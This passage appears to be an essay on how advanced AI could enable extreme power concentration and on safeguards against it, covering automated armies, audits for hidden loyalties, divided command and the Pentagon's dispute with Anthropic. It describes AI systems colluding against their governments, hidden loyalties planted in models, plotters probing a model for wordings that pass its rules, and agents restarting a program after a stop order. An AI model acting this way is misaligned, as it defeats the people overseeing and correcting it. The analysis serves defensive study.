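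*Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026), estimates a 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what the people controlling it intend. Most of that probability comes from scenarios involving a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic leader who allies with a leading AI company. Routes involving company leaders alone add up to only about 8 percent, mainly because the company's own government would probably notice the company's growing power and could intervene.

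These numbers come from intuition and a simple model whose inputs are also intuitions. They do not conflict with Davidson's 10 percent, which concerns one country and accounts for the possibility that superintelligence never arrives. Davidson agrees that leaders who already have few limits on their power are the most dangerous, and thinks China and Russia are at very high risk.

### Intelligence is not power

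Skeptics reject the assumption that a sufficiently intelligent system could take control. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the important quantity is power, the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than intelligence. In their view, an AI gets that power only if people connect it to things that matter and leave it connected.

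History has many examples of expertise failing to bring power. The physicists who built the atomic bomb knew more about it than anyone else, yet they did not control it. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and about 70 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use it against Japan without first making surrender terms public. The petition probably never reached him. Che Guevara's experience of guerrilla war did not save him in Bolivia, where he had no local allies.

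Institutions also change slowly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that advanced AI will transform society, but expect the pace to depend more on human and organizational change than on progress in AI. Before an army could depend on autonomous weapons, it would have to test them, rewrite its rules and retrain its officers. Mistakes along the way would give people time to respond, and a more intelligent model would not by itself speed up any of this.

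Cotra notes that the leading AI companies have been within a few months of each other in capability. An AI that attempted a takeover would therefore face governments, banks and rival companies with AI of nearly equal ability, whereas the Aztecs had nothing comparable to Spanish ships and horses.

Finally, an AI lacks legal standing and a body. It cannot own the data center it runs in, sue anyone who shuts it down, or repair its own cooling system. A data center stops as soon as it loses electricity, whereas a junta can survive a strike for a few weeks if its soldiers have food.

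Together these points make a strong case that no AI acting alone could soon take over a country. An AI would have to succeed at every stage, from hiding its aims to keeping its hardware running, and would need people's help at several of them. Few people would help knowingly, and those who did could change their minds.

The best reply is that people may give AI the power it lacks. Szilard's colleagues were a small group, and the army could ignore them once the bomb worked. AI systems, however, may do a large share of the work in every ministry and company, and governments and companies that refused to use them could fall behind their rivals. Cortés also lacked legal authority for his expedition, and he relied on local allies who thought they were using him.

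Institutions can also change quickly when they are afraid. Ukraine's industry made a few thousand drones in 2022 and around two million in 2024. People still flew most of them, so this shows that an army can adopt new machines quickly, but not that it will give up control of them. Kapoor and colleagues are probably right about ordinary offices and hospitals, but their view is least reassuring when applied to war.

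The skeptics' point that intelligence is not power also applies to opponents with equally good AI. Davidson told AXRP that a president's opponents could ask their AI for excellent advice but could not install it in the government's robots or give it the legal authority of a ministry. Cotra adds that the AI systems defending two rival countries might cooperate against both governments if the systems were badly misaligned, even if they had different goals. That would leave neither government with a reliable defender. This scenario is speculative, though, and the two sets of AI systems would find it hard to coordinate, since each would gain by betraying the other to its own government.

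An AI lacks legal standing and a body. It could work through people instead, but then it would face many of the risks a human plotter does, since those people could refuse, reveal the plot or demand a share of the power. The skeptical case is therefore strongest for an AI that acts for itself in a country where people still do most of the work, and weakest for a head of government who uses AI, because that person already has legal standing and armed force.

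### Losing power without a plotter

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for people to lose power without anyone trying to seize it. It argues that economies, states and cultures have mostly served human interests because they needed people to take part. As AI becomes more competitive at work, decision-making and even companionship, companies and governments will face pressure to use fewer people, and those that resist may lose to those that don't. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits would have less reason to care whether its citizens prosper.

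This can happen at whatever pace institutions allow, so slow institutional change does not prevent it. The methods for studying coups are little help here because the success rate, the commander's threshold and the seven-day rule all require an attempt, and there may never be one.

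## Whether the old defenses work once AI does the work

The workers and officials who refused to serve Wolfgang Kapp in 1920 could stop him because he needed them. If AI had done their jobs, their refusal would not have mattered.

Automation would weaken some defenses sooner than others. A strike could still hurt a ruler who had automated most, but not all, of the economy. But a few battalions can be enough for a coup, so Forethought thinks even a partly automated army would be dangerous. Suppose a president orders 1,000 soldiers to close the legislature, and the operation fails if more than 300 of them refuse. If obedient machines have replaced 800 of the soldiers, the operation succeeds even if all the remaining 200 refuse. A country that automates its army before its power stations and ministries would therefore lose the protection of soldiers' refusal, which can stop a coup within minutes,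 and have to rely on refusals by workers and officials, which take days to have an effect.

Officials restrain a leader more quietly. Most governments have more legal powers than they have staff to use, and a tax office that can audit one person in a hundred has to choose its targets. Forethought warns that a leader with cheap AI could use such powers fully and aim them at opponents. No official would have to agree, and none could delay the work or tell a journalist about it.

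### How far automation has gone

In late 2026, people still fill nearly all the positions in every army and civil service. Since 2012, American policy has required autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, though it does not require a person to approve each shot.

The policy on autonomous weapons may soon change. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, orders an update to it (Constantin, 2026, *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*). The memorandum also directs national security agencies to adopt AI faster and revokes some of the previous administration's restrictions (Council on Foreign Relations, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*).

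The American military already relies on AI for enough classified work that changing suppliers takes months. After a dispute with the AI company Anthropic, the Pentagon ordered the company's products removed in March 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that by September the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI workload to other systems. Using AI for classified work is still a long way from replacing infantry with it, so governments have time to decide whom automated soldiers should obey.

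### Machines that refuse illegal orders

The most direct substitute for a soldier who refuses illegal orders is an AI that also refuses them. Forethought proposes training military and government AI to put the law above any leader, and having many independent groups test it in a wide range of scenarios before deployment. The AI should also refuse to help build hidden loyalties into other systems, even though doing so may be legal.

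An AI system would find it hard to judge in time whether an order is legal. After President Yoon declared martial law in South Korea, the Constitutional Court took four months to remove him from office, but a machine guarding the National Assembly would have had minutes to decide whether to obey. Coups often succeed because undecided troops do nothing, so a machine that does nothing while the authorities disagree could help a coup succeed. A better default might be to keep the legislature and the courts open until a court has ruled.

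Copies of one system also lack the variety that makes human refusal dependable. If each of 1,000 soldiers independently has a 50 percent chance of refusing, about 500 will refuse, and almost certainly at least 300 will. If 1,000 machines run the same model and receive the same order, they may all refuse or all obey.

Testing could make refusal much more likely than that. But a plotter with private access to a copy of the model could test it too, trying out orders in secret as a colonel cannot do with soldiers. If each wording had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of getting past the model's rules, a thousand attempts would have a 63 percent chance of finding one that worked. Forethought therefore wants AI companies to log and review how people use their systems, and to make their security strong enough to stop their own chief executives.

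### Several suppliers and several commanders

Machines need not share a presidential guard's fear that plotters will disband it, so anyone who wants machines to counterbalance each other has to design them to do so. Forethought recommends that armies buy from enough suppliers that no single supplier's systems could carry out a coup. The suppliers must also avoid using the same AI to design their products, since whoever controlled that AI could subvert all the products. Davidson told AXRP that one company's AI could control a robot while another company's AI had the power to shut the robot down.

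Forethought suggests two ways to divide command. Junior officers could each control a small group of machines, so a general who wanted a large force would need the cooperation of many officers who might refuse. Or a single large force could act only when several officials approved, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful orders. The machines would also have a remote off-switch that worked even if their AI had been trained to resist. But whoever held the switch could disarm the army, which would make them a valuable recruit for any plotter.

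### Audits for hidden loyalties

Counterintelligence services look for officers who secretly serve someone else. Investigators can examine an AI system more thoroughly than an officer if they have enough access. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed.

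Forethought wants auditors to see all of this, along with the training code and the record of who changed it. Inspecting a system when the army buys it may be too late, because a company's internal AI, if already disloyal, may have worked hard to make the product pass. Companies can also take a digital fingerprint of a model right after training and later check that the model still matches it. This would reveal tampering after that point, but not whether the original model was loyal.

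Auditors can measure their own skill by having a separate team plant hidden loyalties for them to find. If they found all 20 planted loyalties, the 3/n rule used earlier for rich democracies would still allow a miss rate of up to 15 percent. A real plotter might also use a method that the team had not thought of. The auditors' AI tools could be weaker than the system they were inspecting, or disloyal themselves. Davidson's answer on AXRP is to have two companies audit each other's models, which they train separately. If one company's model had a hidden loyalty, there would be little reason to suspect that the other's shared it.

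### Sharing the strongest systems

Rival parties and institutions restrain each other partly because none is much stronger than the rest. To preserve this balance, Forethought wants many groups to have access to the best AI, with different rules for different abilities:

| Ability | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Strategic advice | The public where possible; otherwise all political parties, auditors, company staff and foreign governments |
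| Hacking | First the people who secure critical systems, under supervision, then others |
| AI research | Company employees and auditors, so that no one can build loyalties others cannot detect |
| Weapons research | Few people, with several government bodies watching |

Legislators from every major party should also learn what the strongest systems can do and who is using them.

Access to good AI would help opposition parties most against a gradual takeover. They could notice that ten minor legal changes added up to a major one, and they would have months to respond. It would help them much less once a president had obedient machines.

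### When separate safeguards fail together

Several safeguards can look independent and still share a weakness. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (November 2026) draws on counterbalancing to argue that dividing control over AI helps only if no one coalition can disable every route to recovery. A route to recovery is a way for the lawful authorities to stop or correct AI systems after something has gone wrong. An analyst can apply this test by listing everything each route relies on and then finding the smallest set whose capture would break every route.

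Suppose a government has three ways to stop its military robots. The company that runs the models can halt them, a separate monitoring system can switch the robots off, and officers on site can disconnect them. Each of these fails if a plotter captures any supplier it relies on. The last column assumes each supplier has an independent 10 percent chance of capture.

| Arrangement | Route 1 relies on | Route 2 relies on | Route 3 relies on | Captures needed | Chance of losing all three |
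|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared supplier | A | A | A | 1 | 10% |
| Overlapping suppliers | A and B | B and C | C and A | 2 | 2.8% |
| Nothing shared | A | B | C | 3 | 0.1% |

When the routes have overlapping suppliers, no single supplier serves all of them, but capturing any two suppliers is enough to compromise every route. A government that checked only for a single point of failure would miss this.

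The chance of losing every route would also rise, from 0.1 percent to about 1.1 percent, if A, B and C all used the same login service and that service had a 1 percent chance of capture. Nearly all of that risk would come from the login service. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* therefore counts two brands as one if they run on the same underlying controls. It also cites a 1986 experiment in which programs written separately by different people failed together far more often than they would have by chance.

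In the paper's own example, a government has ordered a military AI program to stop, and five AI agents run the computers around it. A scheduling agent may label the program critical and create a standby copy. Because the copy did not exist when officials gave the stop order, the order does not cover it. A continuity agent, whose job is to keep critical services running, then starts the copy. The program is running again, though both agents stayed within their permissions.

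No agent can defeat the stop alone from the normal starting conditions, but 10 of the 31 possible groups of agents can. A different office approves each of the four emergency powers that make this possible. None of these powers is dangerous by itself, but 7 of the 16 possible combinations are. If officials reviewed the powers one at a time, they would make the same mistake that helps elected leaders dismantle checks step by step.

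Recovery is also harder than it first appears. With independent monitoring and a separate login, officials could find the copy and stop it, but the continuity agent could start another. The stop lasts only if it also blocks restarts, or if officials take away the agent's power to restart anything, even services that should be restored, such as hospital records or air defenses. The paper works this out by hand for agents that follow fixed rules. It shows what a set of permissions would allow, but does not estimate how often real systems would do it.

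### Bad laws and slow decisions

Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast AXRP, worries that AI loyal to the law could make states too stable. The United States exists because some British colonies broke away illegally. In April 1974, junior officers in Portugal illegally overthrew a dictatorship that had lasted four decades, and free elections followed a year later. If Portugal's army had been made up of law-abiding machines, it might have defended the dictator instead.

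Davidson agreed that AI should not freeze today's rules, and said people need a way to change them together. That works in a democracy, but the Portuguese dictatorship controlled the process for changing its laws. A narrower rule would do more under a dictatorship. Forethought tentatively suggests that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, and that only human soldiers should deal with an uprising. Under this rule, such weapons would have left the Portuguese regime's fate to people. But they also couldn't defend a democracy against its own citizens if they attempted a coup, so the country would need to keep enough human soldiers to do so.

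Obedience to the law is also a poor defense against a leader who can rewrite it. For example, AI officials who followed the law would have helped Chávez's allies enlarge Venezuela's Supreme Court. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* adds that strong controls over AI strengthen whoever holds them, so where one leader already dominates, those controls could make the security services more obedient to that leader.

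Dividing control may also slow a country's defense. The paper names paralysis as the main risk of giving several institutions a veto. The length of the delay depends on the voting rule. Suppose any three of five officials can approve a large operation, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of going along with a coup. At least three would go along about 6 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a lone commander. If each official were reachable 90 percent of the time in an emergency, at least three would be reachable 99 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for a lone commander. So divided command can be both safer and more reliable, though three people take longer to decide than one. The 6 percent figure is correct only if the officials judge independently, which is doubtful if the president appointed all five.

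Sharing dangerous abilities also risks leaks. If 50 people could use a powerful hacking system and each had a 1 percent chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak would be about 40 percent. Forethought accepts that one central, well-guarded AI project could protect such secrets better and reduce the pressure to race. But outsiders might be unable to check its work. Davidson thinks a carefully designed central project would still be safer than the present arrangement, in which little constrains companies or presidents. He thinks several well-regulated companies would be even safer.

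### Leaders who remove the safeguards

The people these safeguards are meant to restrain often have the power to abolish them. Forethought concedes this and gives several replies. A government cannot change the terms of a contract by itself. Removing a safeguard is hard to justify when it has few drawbacks. Many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, so even a removable obstacle may be enough to deter them. And leaders who don't know who will be able to seize power have a reason to support limits on everyone.

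Another reason to adopt safeguards early is that cancelling them is visible. If a president has to cancel an existing rule against loyal machines, judges, officers and legislators all see at the same moment that something is wrong. If the rule never existed, the president could simply order such machines.

Contract terms are a weaker defense than they seem, because a government that dislikes one supplier's terms can look for another supplier, as the Pentagon did in 2026.

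### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic sold its AI model Claude to the American military on terms that ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes a court opinion on the dispute that followed. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. On February 24, he gave Anthropic three days to accept. Anthropic refused, and on March 3 he formally declared Claude a supply chain risk.

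Courts disagreed about whether he could. In August a federal judge in California struck down one version of the label as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold another version, under a different law. The majority was concerned about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The dissenting judge thought the law was written with hostile states in mind, to deal with suppliers who might sabotage a product, and did not fit a contractor that openly enforced its own terms. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

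Both sides had a serious argument. Anthropic said AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. The government did not want a private company to decide which lawful operations its army could carry out. Under the contract term "any lawful use," the department decides what is lawful and the AI complies. AI that follows the law, though it sounds similar, would judge for itself and refuse some orders that the department had approved.

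The outcome so far shows a drawback of having several suppliers. Relying on more than one protects an army against a disloyal company, but it also makes each company's refusal easier to overcome, just as strikers have less power when an employer can hire replacements. A company's limits would hold much better if its rivals insisted on the same ones.

Constantin reports that the June memorandum went further, barring vendors from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on unless the government approves first. This guards against a real danger, since a company that could switch off or secretly alter an army's AI might use that power to stage its own coup. But if the president were plotting the coup, the company would need the president's own government to approve a shutdown. By the recovery-route test, the company's off-switch no longer counts as separate from the executive.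 Giving a court, rather than the executive, the power to approve a shutdown would keep the off-switch separate without leaving the decision to the company.

### Company rules and the law

AI companies have begun to write rules about seizures of power. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, forbids the model to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. It compares Claude's refusal to refusals by the soldiers and officials whose cooperation earlier usurpers needed. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, prohibits using them for mass surveillance or in ways that erode participation in civic life. These rules are close to what Forethought recommended in April 2025. But a company can rewrite its own rules, and Anthropic's constitution covers only its general-purpose models. Anthropic says some of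 its specialized models do not fully fit the constitution.

Legislation has mostly addressed dangers other than coups. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military or national security purposes, so a European company that refused a military use could rely only on its contract, as Constantin notes. California passed a law in September 2025 that protects some employees who report catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The law defines a catastrophe by deaths, injuries and property damage, which a bloodless coup might not cause.
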